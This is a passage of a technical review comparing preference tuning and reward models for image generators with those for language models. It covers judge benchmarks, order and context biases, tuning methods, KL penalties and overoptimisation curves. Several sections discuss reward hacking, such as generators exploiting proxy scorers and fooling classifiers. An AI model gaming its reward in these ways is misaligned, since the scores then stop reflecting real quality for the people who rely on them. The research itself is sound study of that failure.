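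The same problem affects judgement of text about images. The best judges scored 72% on *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), the predecessor of Hu and colleagues' benchmark, when it was introduced. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 91.1% on it, but only 73.4% on VL-RewardBench, which also tests judgement of text about images. Its 74.4% for judging generated images falls between those two scores.

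Comparing columns within Multimodal RewardBench 2 is safer, but not entirely safe. The paper applied the nine-judge filter to the three generation tasks but not to reasoning, so the filter could explain why Gemini 3 Pro scores five points higher on reasoning than on text-to-image.

### Does training on text help?

Skill at judging text carries over most clearly to judging text about images. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained the same vision-language model on one preference dataset at a time. The model averaged 71.5% on three benchmarks of text about images after training on 63,000 text-only pairs, compared with 64.0% after training on two million multimodal pairs. Training on another multimodal dataset gave 74.0%.

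Text data improved judgements about mathematics and safety, which involve a lot of reading. But on pairs that test for hallucination (claims that the image doesn't support), four text-only datasets gave accuracies between 58% and 63%, while three multimodal datasets gave 78% to 96%. Text preferences apparently taught the model little about checking a statement against a picture. Zhang and colleagues did not test judgement of generated images.

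Changing the base model can also make a reward model better at judging text about images but worse at judging pure text. After the same training, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 80.2% on text about images, compared with 72.1% for one built on InternVL3-8B. On pure text, the Qwen-based model averaged 63.0% and the InternVL-based model 76.8%.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, used text on a larger scale. They trained a judge that writes out its reasoning and then chooses between two outputs, and rewarded it for choosing the one people had preferred. They trained it first on 400,000 text pairs with its vision components frozen, then on 20,000 multimodal pairs with captions in place of the images or videos, and finally on 20,000 pairs with the actual images or videos.

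On VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose from 66.6% for a judge trained only on multimodal pairs to 75.9%. Without the text stage it was 68.8%, so most of the gain depended on text. (Leaving out that stage also removed some initial training on written explanations, so reinforcement learning may not deserve all the credit.)

Accuracy on generated images also rose, from 70.2% to 75.7% on GenAI-Bench. But Wang and colleagues don't report results on this task for a model trained without the text stage, so the caption and image stages could have produced the gain. A plain Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same multimodal data already reached 72.3%.

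Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, with a worse result, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their reward model was a linear layer, or "head", on a frozen vision-language model. They trained the head without human preferences, using web captions and altered copies of them. If the real caption describes two brown horses beside a red fence, the copy might say the fence is blue, and the head learns to score the real caption higher.

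The head works well on text about images. Built on a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The researchers then used a head trained on captions, built on a 2-billion-parameter model, to choose the best of 12 generated images for each of 160 difficult prompts. An object detector checked each chosen image, including its colours, much as GenEval does.

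Choosing at random gave a correct image 76.5% of the time. The caption-trained head did 6.5 points worse (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.6). Heads trained on pairs of generated images did better than random. The best one, on an 8-billion-parameter model, learned from 3,000 pairs that the detector had labelled and beat random choice by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3).

A reward model can learn to reject a false colour in a caption and still do worse than chance at rejecting the wrong colour in a picture. This may be partly a weakness of small models. Larger caption-trained heads learned a usable signal for edited images. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 59.9% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but the same underlying model scored 64.6% when Hu and colleagues asked it which output was better.

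Benchmark accuracy may not predict how well a judge selects outputs. Seven general judges' scores on Hu and colleagues' benchmark had correlations above 0.8 with the quality of the outputs those judges picked from eight candidates. Li and colleagues found no such relation among their own heads when the heads chose between captions or answers. Both results can be true because the general judges varied much more in ability than the heads did.

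### The order of the candidates, and their company

Some faults of text judges carry over to images. Language models judging text can change their verdict when two answers swap places, and vision-language models can do the same with images. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B gave conflicting verdicts on 45% of pairs of highly ranked images when the order changed.

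Asking in both orders and adding the log-odds can cancel this effect. Suppose a judge's log-odds for image A over image B would be m if order didn't matter, and coming first adds b in an image's favour. The log-odds for A are then m + b when A comes first and m − b when it comes second, which sum to 2m. If m is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the judge picks whichever image comes first, but the sum of 0.6 correctly favours A. This method assumes that b is the same in both orders.

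Chang and colleagues then tested judges for a less familiar fault. If a judge prefers image A to image B, adding an image D that is worse than both should not make it choose B. The economist Amartya Sen formulated this as a condition of rational choice, although people also violate it. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B chose A from three images, but chose B after the researchers added an image made for a different prompt, which it had rated 1.1 out of 10.

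To measure this systematically, the experiment used 300 prompts from HPDv2. For each prompt, the judge saw the three images that people had ranked highest, plus a fourth. The judge itself had to rate the fourth image at least a point below both A and B, and the image had to lose to each of them in both presentation orders. The experiment used up to fifty such images, one at a time, to test whether the winner depended on which one was added. Because even tiny changes can alter a judge's answer, the control used fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image.

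| Judge | Winner varied with different worse images | Winner varied with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% of sets | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% |
| UnifiedReward, 7B version | 46.4% | 17.6% |

The difference is between 22 and 31 percentage points for every judge. These figures cover fifty attempts, so they don't mean that adding one bad image changes the winner 40% of the time. A single worse image changed the winner about as often as a plain grey square did. The problem is therefore more that a judge's choice between two images depends on whatever else is shown than that bad images are misleading.

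This matters for training methods that score a group of images together. In groups of eight from one generator, replacing an image that lost every comparison changed the judge's favourite among the other seven in 17.6 percentage points more groups than the near-copies did. Averaging over different orders reduced the difference only to 11.8 points.

Showing the judge two images at a time, in both orders, nearly removed it. The difference in the main test fell to 1.4 points or less for all five judges. The choices also improved. When picking the best of nine images, Qwen3-VL-8B captured 38.0% of the possible gain in human ratings, compared with 27.6% when it saw all nine at once. This method requires 56 questions instead of one for a group of eight images.

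Chang and colleagues found the same effect when Qwen3-VL-8B judged written answers, so it isn't specific to images. They also cite earlier work in which adding a third text reply reversed a language model's preference between two others.

Model judges also tend to favor answers with images over text-only answers. On pairs of this kind in the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better answer had images, but only 38.9% when it was text alone. The gap was 17.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

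### Stated content and everything else

Judges do best on images when the instruction has a fairly definite answer. In the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scores 84.6% when judging edits that add a lot of text, such as turning a photograph into a poster, and 68.5% when judging edits that combine several images. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), it scores 96.7% on edits that translate text within an image and 94.7% on chart edits, but 81.4% on edits that beautify portraits.

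This fits the idea that skill at following instructions and checking stated content carries over from text, while skill at judging appearance lags behind. But EditReward, a specialised scorer, was also far better at charts (92.4%) than at portraits (59.0%), so the chart pairs may be easier. Neither benchmark reports how consistent people were on each type of edit.

Comparing models of similar size gives better evidence on appearance. On HPDv3, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.2% as a general judge, while HPSv3, built on a 7-billion-parameter model and trained on people's choices between pictures, scored 76.9%. It seems that models have to learn much of what people like in a picture from such choices.

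Written reasoning doesn't reliably make up for this. When Gambashidze and colleagues replaced their basic judge's reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking", its accuracy on newer images rose from 72% to 73%, a difference well within the margin of error. The reasoning helped after they also rewarded the judge for explanations that led a second model to agree. Accuracy was then 76% with the reasoning and 70% without it.

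There is less evidence on how well judges assess fine structure, because these benchmarks don't separate pairs decided by a misshapen hand from pairs decided by a missing object. General judges do overlook many artefacts, so one that accurately checks for the content stated in the prompt may still miss a sixth finger.

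## How does a reward reach an image generator?

Developers have four main ways to tune an image generator on preferences. They can backpropagate the reward score through the picture, make the denoising steps that produced good pictures more probable, train directly on preference pairs, or turn scored pictures into modified training data. Only the first method doesn't work for ordinary text generation. The other three are adapted from language models, and each has to avoid computing the probability of a finished image, which is hard to do for a diffusion model.

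With a language model, the usual method is a policy gradient. Developers sample a reply y, score it, and move the weights in the direction

(r(y) − b) × gradient of log π(y)

Here b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Training makes replies that score above b more probable and those that score below it less probable. The method treats the reward as a black box, but it needs log π(y), which is easy to compute for a language model.

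| Method for images | What it needs from people or the reward | What it computes in the generator | Counterpart for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, DRaFT | A score with a gradient | The effect of the weights on the final pixels | None for sampled tokens |
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Any score | The probability of each denoising step | Policy gradients over tokens |
| Diffusion-DPO | Preference pairs | The denoising error on both images | DPO, with exact probabilities |
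| DiffusionNFT | Any score | The denoising error on the generator's own images | A similar method called NFT |

### Gradients through the picture

A scorer such as PickScore is a smooth function of the pixels, so software can compute how much the score would rise if any one pixel became slightly brighter. In a diffusion model, the pixels are a smooth function of the weights, so software can use the chain rule to compute how to change every weight to raise the score.

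Sampling text breaks this chain. Suppose a reply contains the word "large". A small change to the weights might raise the probability of "huge" from 20% to 21%, but the sampled word is still "large" and the score stays the same. After a bigger change the word flips and the score jumps, so neither case gives a slope to follow. Token-based image generators have the same problem because they sample entries from a codebook. The difference therefore comes from how diffusion models work rather than from images themselves.

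ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, denoises as usual up to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40 out of 40, predicts the finished image in one jump, scores it, and sends the gradient back through only that step. It uses late steps because Xu and colleagues found that scores are uninformative earlier. Always using the last step made training very unstable. They also kept some of the original training loss to stop the generator from overfitting quickly.

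*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes DRaFT, a method that scores the actual final image and sends the gradient back through the sampling process. The gradient can go back through all 50 steps, but it then tends to explode, and using only the last few steps worked better. Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.303 with all 50 steps, 0.350 with the last five and 0.347 with only the last one.

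The last result conflicts with the instability Xu and colleagues encountered. One possible reason is that Clark and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the network (LoRA), which limits how much the generator can change. Training through only the last step also affects the earlier steps, because the same network performs them all. The new weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed much.

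Gradients make this route fast. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, an early policy-gradient method. DRaFT's gradient shows which way to adjust each weight, whereas DDPO has only one number per image to learn from. But DRaFT needs a reward with a usable gradient. A person's vote doesn't have one, and neither does a count of the dogs in a picture, although developers can sometimes build a smooth substitute, as Clark and colleagues did for JPEG compression and object detection.

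### Denoising steps as actions

DDPO applies the policy gradient to the steps of the denoising process instead of the finished image. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action as the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward comes only at the end.

This works because each step is a random draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian) around the picture that the network predicts. The probability of such a draw has a simple formula:

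log-probability of a step = −|next picture − predicted picture|² / (2 × variance) + constant

Adding these values over all steps gives the log-probability of the whole denoising path, which replaces log π(y). Training makes the generator more likely to repeat steps that led to high-scoring images.

Flow-matching models need one more change because they normally remove noise deterministically. A given starting noise always leads to the same image, so individual steps have no probabilities to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the network's prediction so that, in theory, the distribution of images stays the same. DanceGRPO takes a similar approach. Flow-GRPO learned slowly when it added too little noise, because its samples were too alike, and too much noise degraded the images until they earned no reward.

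Both methods take their learning rule from GRPO, an algorithm for language models. GRPO turns each score into an advantage through the group normalisation described earlier:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every step in that image's path, and a negative one lowers it. The rule doesn't identify which step was responsible for a good or bad result. Language models trained on a single score per reply have the same problem.

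Flow-GRPO can use any score as a reward, including checks that have no gradient. With GenEval's detector as the reward, it raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. Because the detector is known to make errors, some of that gain may come from drawing objects in ways the detector recognises. But the generator also improved on a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, from 0.59 to 0.68 for counting and from 0.29 to 0.54 for positions in the picture. After training to draw two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

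### Preference pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It reverses the earlier formula for the best generator, with its factor of e^(r/β), to express the reward in terms of the generator:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for both outputs in a pair. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels it and leaves

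loss = −log σ(β × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β × log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

where A is the preferred output. A language model can compute all four probabilities exactly. Training raises the probability of A relative to B, compared with the original model.

Diffusion-DPO replaces these probabilities with lower bounds on their logarithms, computed from denoising error. It adds noise to each image in the pair and measures how well the network predicts that noise. A smaller error, averaged over noise levels with suitable weights, gives a higher bound. Training therefore improves the network's predictions for the preferred image relative to the rejected one, with the original network as the reference.

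In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a further approximation. Averaging over all noise levels before applying the logistic function would take a lot of computation, so Diffusion-DPO applies the function at individual noise levels and averages the losses. Because −log σ is convex, the result is never smaller than the loss computed by averaging first, so training minimises an upper bound on that loss. Zheng and colleagues argue that such approximations introduce a systematic bias. The loss also depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, and a lower bound on each doesn't bound their difference.

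Xue and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with either HPSv2.1 or CLIP as the only reward:

| Method | HPSv2.1 score after training on it | CLIP score after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DPO barely changed either score. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced DanceGRPO, and another team might have got better results from the competing methods. The table also covers only the proxy reward.

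### Scored images as training data

DiffusionNFT adapts the ordinary training of diffusion models to use images the generator itself made, and trains the generator away from the bad ones. It requires neither the gradient of the reward nor the probability of the path that produced an image.

For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images. The method converts each raw score into a weight r between 0 and 1:

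r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (score − group average) / Z, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Z sets the scale, and an average image gets 0.5. The method then mixes the image with noise and computes the true velocity v, which is the direction from the image towards the noise in the flow-matching version. The loss is

loss = r × |v⁺ − v|² + (1 − r) × |v⁻ − v|²

with v⁺ = (1 − β) × v_old + β × v_new and v⁻ = (1 + β) × v_old − β × v_new

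Here v_old is the prediction of the network that made the image, v_new is the prediction of the network being trained, and β is a step-size setting unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. When β is 1, v⁺ is the new prediction and v⁻ is the new prediction reflected through the old one.

Taking a single noisy image and solving for the smallest loss shows what this does:

v_new − v_old = (2r − 1) × (v − v_old) / β

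With β = 1, an image with r = 1 moves the prediction all the way to the true velocity, as in ordinary training. An average image, with r = 0.5, leaves the prediction unchanged. An image with r = 0 moves the prediction equally far in the opposite direction, away from that image. A smaller β makes both moves larger.

Zheng and colleagues found DiffusionNFT 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in direct comparisons. On GenEval, it reached 98% in about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. DiffusionNFT stores only finished images, which any sampler can generate. Ban and colleagues chose it to tune the generators they entered on Arena's leaderboard.

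Rewards collapsed almost at once without the term for bad images. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with language models, where training only on good answers remains a strong baseline. Diffusion and text may really differ here, but the comparison relies on separate experiments with different tasks and rewards. Running the same test on a token-based image generator would help show whether the difference comes from the medium or the type of generator.

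### What a KL penalty measures

KL divergence usually measures something different in a diffusion model than in a language model. A language model's output is its sequence of tokens, so comparing the probabilities of whole sequences compares the outputs themselves. For a diffusion model, the comparison is usually between whole denoising paths, which include the noisy intermediate images that the user never sees as well as the final image.

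Because the distribution of final images is hard to compute, developers penalise changes in the individual steps instead. *DPOK* (2023) was an early example of using such upper bounds, and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) still adds up the KL divergence of each step. The total is the KL divergence between whole paths, and it splits into two parts:

KL(paths) = KL(final images) + average KL(paths that end in the same image)

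The last term can't be negative, so the path KL is never smaller than the image KL. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) uses the same inequality for generated crystals and draws the same contrast with language models.

A toy generator shows how large the gap can be. Suppose it first makes one of two rough sketches, each with probability 50%, and then draws a cat or a dog with equal probability whichever sketch it made. Tuning changes the sketch probabilities to 90% and 10% but leaves the second step alone. Users still get cats and dogs equally often, so the image KL is zero. The path KL is

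0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

A path KL of 10 is therefore compatible with an image KL anywhere from 0 to 10, while a KL of 10 between two language models' replies measures the difference between their outputs directly. The same KL figure can represent different amounts of change in images and text, so we can't compare where quality starts to fall by plotting both curves on the same KL axis.

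The path KL also depends on the sampler. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at time t, for a step of length Δt with noise level σ, is

KL of a step = (Δt / 2) × (σ(1 − t) / (2t) + 1 / σ)² × |v_new − v_original|²

Halfway through the process, lowering the noise level σ from 0.7 to 0.35 makes the KL 2.9 times as large for the same change in the network's prediction. As σ approaches zero, the KL grows without limit. Two teams that tune the same generator could therefore report very different KL values just because they inject different amounts of noise.

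Many penalties approximate the path KL even more loosely. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, explain that the usual penalty is the squared difference between the new and original velocities. This equals the path KL if the weight at each time is right, but faster methods often use rule-of-thumb weights, which make the match less exact. Clark and colleagues computed their version of the penalty only at the last denoising step.

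Passaro and colleagues propose adding a reward term that compares the generated images with those of the original generator. One version uses the distances between images in the compressed space where the generator works. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, these terms increased variety by up to 29% and reduced drift by up to 12% at the same reward, compared with the velocity penalty alone. This suggests that the velocity penalty does not prevent some unwanted changes in the images.

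An imperfect penalty can still help. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without such a penalty, then used an automatic scorer called DeQA to measure image quality on other prompts. The untuned generator scored 4.07.

| Reward | Reward reached, without and with penalty | Image quality without penalty | Image quality with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 and 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
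| Accuracy of lettering | 0.93 and 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 23.41 and 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The penalty barely reduced the reward, although training took longer. With PickScore as the reward, images kept their quality without the penalty but lost their variety. Xue and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference in performance and leave the penalty out by default. The two teams used different generators and rewards, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

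### When tiny score gaps drive training

GRPO's normalisation can greatly inflate trivial gaps like those seen earlier with CLIP and HPSv2.1. Suppose four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their average is 0.3015 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same advantages, so the generator learns as much from differences of a thousandth of a point as from obvious differences in quality.

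Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They instead have a vision-language model compare every pair of images in the group, and use each image's share of wins as its reward. On their prompt-following benchmark, FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3 before tuning, 63.6 after tuning on UnifiedReward scores, and 69.5 after tuning on win rates.

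But win rates don't remove the effect the method is meant to fix. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation again, which removes the wider spread of the win rates and gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are.

The improvement more likely has another source. A different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, produced the win rates, and it may rank images better. Ranking also limits the influence of a single extreme score. Isolating the effect of normalisation would require deriving both the scores and the win rates from the same model.

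Text rewards go through the same arithmetic, so a learned text scorer that gives four replies almost equal scores would cause the same problem. How often this happens depends on how tightly the scores cluster and whether the small gaps carry information. Wang and colleagues started all eight images in a group from the same noise, which probably made the images more alike, and their scores closer, than if each had started from its own noise.

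Rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer, largely avoid the problem. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, there are no differences to learn from. If exactly one is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the gap between rewards reflects a real difference between answers. A yes-or-no check on an image avoids the problem in the same way, so the problem depends more on the kind of reward than on whether the output is text or an image.

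DiffusionNFT also allows the scale Z to come from outside the group, as the standard deviation of scores across all prompts. With Z = 0.05, the four images above with nearly equal scores would get weights between 0.485 and 0.515, and the generator would hardly change.

### Do direct gradients hack rewards faster?

An adversarial pattern is a change to an image that strongly affects a network's output but means little to a person. Gradients are a standard tool for finding such patterns. ReFL and DRaFT might therefore exploit a reward model's flaws sooner than a policy gradient, which learns only from images the generator produces.

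Clark and colleagues showed that this route can produce adversarial images. They tuned Stable Diffusion so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. However, fooling the classifier was the goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the same thing happens by accident when the reward is a preference model.

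Their ordinary experiments do show rapid overoptimisation. Tuning for an aesthetic score first improved the images, then produced nearly the same picture again and again. Randomly switching off 95% of the scorer's units might have made a single weakness harder to exploit, but it did not prevent the repetition. The generator may have found one kind of image that the scorer rates highly for understandable reasons, so the repetition doesn't by itself show that it found an adversarial pattern.

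Direct tuning is also more constrained than a classic adversarial attack, which can alter each pixel of one image separately. ReFL and DRaFT change weights that the generator uses for every prompt, so they can only introduce patterns the network can produce across many images.

Policy gradients also fail. In the clearest case, image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a penalty. Flow-GRPO used only the score, so no gradient from GenEval's detector reached the generator. A simpler explanation is that the reward did not measure image quality, so nothing stopped quality from falling.

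Learned rewards cause problems by this route too. Xue and colleagues tuned the generator FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone with DanceGRPO, and its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO, which lowered its prompt-following score from 61.3 to 58.8 and oversaturated the images. Three automatic quality scorers not used in training still rated the results slightly higher than before.

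DiffusionNFT also uses only scores, and it can still over-optimize them. When Ban and colleagues used it to tune FLUX.2-dev on either PickScore or their own preference model alone, the score kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then declined.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes visual generators as more susceptible to reward hacking than language models. Direct gradients from the reward model can't fully explain such a difference, because image generators can fail even without them.

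Direct gradients raise the score with far less computation, so the same amount of computation can take a generator further past the point where quality peaks. That doesn't establish whether they damage quality more at a given score. Testing this would require tuning the same generator on the same reward by both routes, stopping each run at the same score, and asking people which images they prefer.

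## Does overoptimisation look the same in images as in text?

In both media, the proxy reward can keep rising after true quality has stopped improving. For text, researchers have fitted curves that describe when quality peaks and how it falls afterwards. Nobody seems to have done this for image generators, so a comparison has to rely mostly on symptoms, which look quite different. Language models produce padding and confident errors, while image generators produce garish colours, deformed objects and repetitive pictures.

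### The curves for text

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge quality at every stage of tuning would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

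They expressed the result in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. If the original model's average score counts as zero, then

best-of-N: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

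If α = 1 and β = 0.2, true reward under best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Beyond that point, the selected replies are worse than the original model's ordinary output. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, so in this example best-of-N could realistically pass the peak but not fall back to zero.

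The decline is slower for reinforcement learning because log d grows more slowly than d. With the same α and β, the peak would be at d = e⁴, or about 55. Reinforcement learning also uses much more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation under the two methods. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the proxy score instead of KL.

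Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxy models gave better results, and that a larger language model gained less from tuning but peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it limited how far the model drifted but didn't improve quality at a given KL.

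Random error in the proxy explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Among outputs that score one point above average on the proxy, the average gain in true reward is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the noise in the proxy has the same variance as the true reward, half of the apparent improvement is real. True reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall. A fall in quality must have another cause, such as a spurious feature or outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

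### Direct methods and the amount of data

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. When the constraint on KL was loose, the best results usually came after only a quarter of one pass through the training data.

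The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than its exact formula.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

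√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, drifting further from the original model no longer raises the achievable gain. More data raises the limit, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this on text, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, but plain log M did about equally well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of existing replies, so it is still unclear whether the rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

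Their derivation treats outputs simply as items with normally distributed rewards. It could therefore apply to images too, but the experiments don't test that.

### Is there a curve for images?

Overoptimisation apparently looks different in images than in text. One obstacle to comparing them is the KL divergence on the horizontal axis. The KL that researchers can compute for a diffusion model, as in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), is only an upper bound on the change that users see.

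The vertical axis is a problem too. A strong image scorer could serve as the gold model, as in Gao and colleagues' work, and avoid the cost of human judgements. But the curve would then leave out any fault the scorer misses, and image scorers miss many artefacts.

Some evidence supports the general pattern. For example, Ban and colleagues saw a decline when they tuned on a preference reward alone. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes early stopping as one way to limit such damage.

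Reward model size also seems to matter for both images and text. *RewardDance* (2025) compares image reward models from 1 to 26 billion parameters and finds that larger ones lead to better images. This agrees with the text result, but it doesn't show where quality peaks or how quickly it falls afterwards.

### Best-of-N as a common axis

Best-of-N gets around the problem with the horizontal axis, because its KL depends on how the outputs rank rather than on how likely the generator was to produce them. For a given output, let u be the share of possible outputs for the same prompt that score lower. The output wins only if all N − 1 competitors score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Among the winners, log u averages −1/N, which gives

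KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original model, log N − (N − 1)/N, is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000, whether the outputs are text replies, diffusion images or images made from tokens.

For diffusion models, this also makes the KL divergence of final images equal to that of denoising paths. Selection depends only on the finished image, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities of different paths to the same image.

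The formula assumes that scores don't tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that when scores do tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the true KL. In their example, a model has just two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better one almost every time, so the true KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound with a proof that, according to Beirami and colleagues, also covers diffusion models.

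A learned scorer rarely gives two different images exactly the same score, so the formula should be accurate for PickScore or HPSv3. It is less suitable for a language model that often repeats the same short answer, or for a detector that only passes or fails an image.

Researchers could repeat Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiment on images, again plotting the results against KL divergence. They would generate thousands of images per prompt, pick the best of N for increasing values of N, and ask people to judge the selected images. Equal KL would mean that selection was equally strong for images and text, but the change might not be equally noticeable.

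Existing best-of-N studies on images show some symptoms of overoptimisation but not the overoptimisation curve. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) selected images of a requested class using classifiers built on two vision networks. A standard measure of image quality improved with more candidates, but the images became less varied. They call this "verifier hacking". *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) describes a similar problem for a generator that doesn't use diffusion. Selecting for beauty can favour images that ignore details of the prompt, while selecting by CLIPScore can reduce visual quality.

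### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning for images

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling on images. The first method used Flow-GRPO to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's detector, and the second drew several images from the untuned generator. The test used 398 new prompts in GenEval's style, and an image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both accepted it.

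By this measure, tuning raised the chance that a single image was correct from 41.2% to 68.0%. The untuned generator needed about 7.5 images per prompt to match the tuned one, even if a correct image was always picked when there was one. When a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images instead, its choice was correct only 58.8% of the time.

People saw a smaller gap, accepting 70.4% of the best-of-16 images and 75.9% of the single images from the tuned generator. The difference of 5.5 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 10.3.

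The tuned generator's advantage over best-of-16 depended on the type of prompt. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, and on these the tuned generator was 37 points ahead. On the rest, best-of-16 was about as good. Even a person looking through eight untuned images found a correct one for only 52% of the position prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92%.

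The tuned generator solved 20 prompts that the untuned one missed in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the untuned generator solved only half of those 20, so tuning did more than reduce the number of attempts needed.

Gao and colleagues could tell which method used less KL for text, but these results don't allow that comparison for images because the tuned generator's image KL is unknown. The results also don't show overoptimisation, because Bhatnagar measured whether images matched their prompts rather than how good they looked, and tested finished generators instead of tracking quality during training.

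### Four rewards, one image generator

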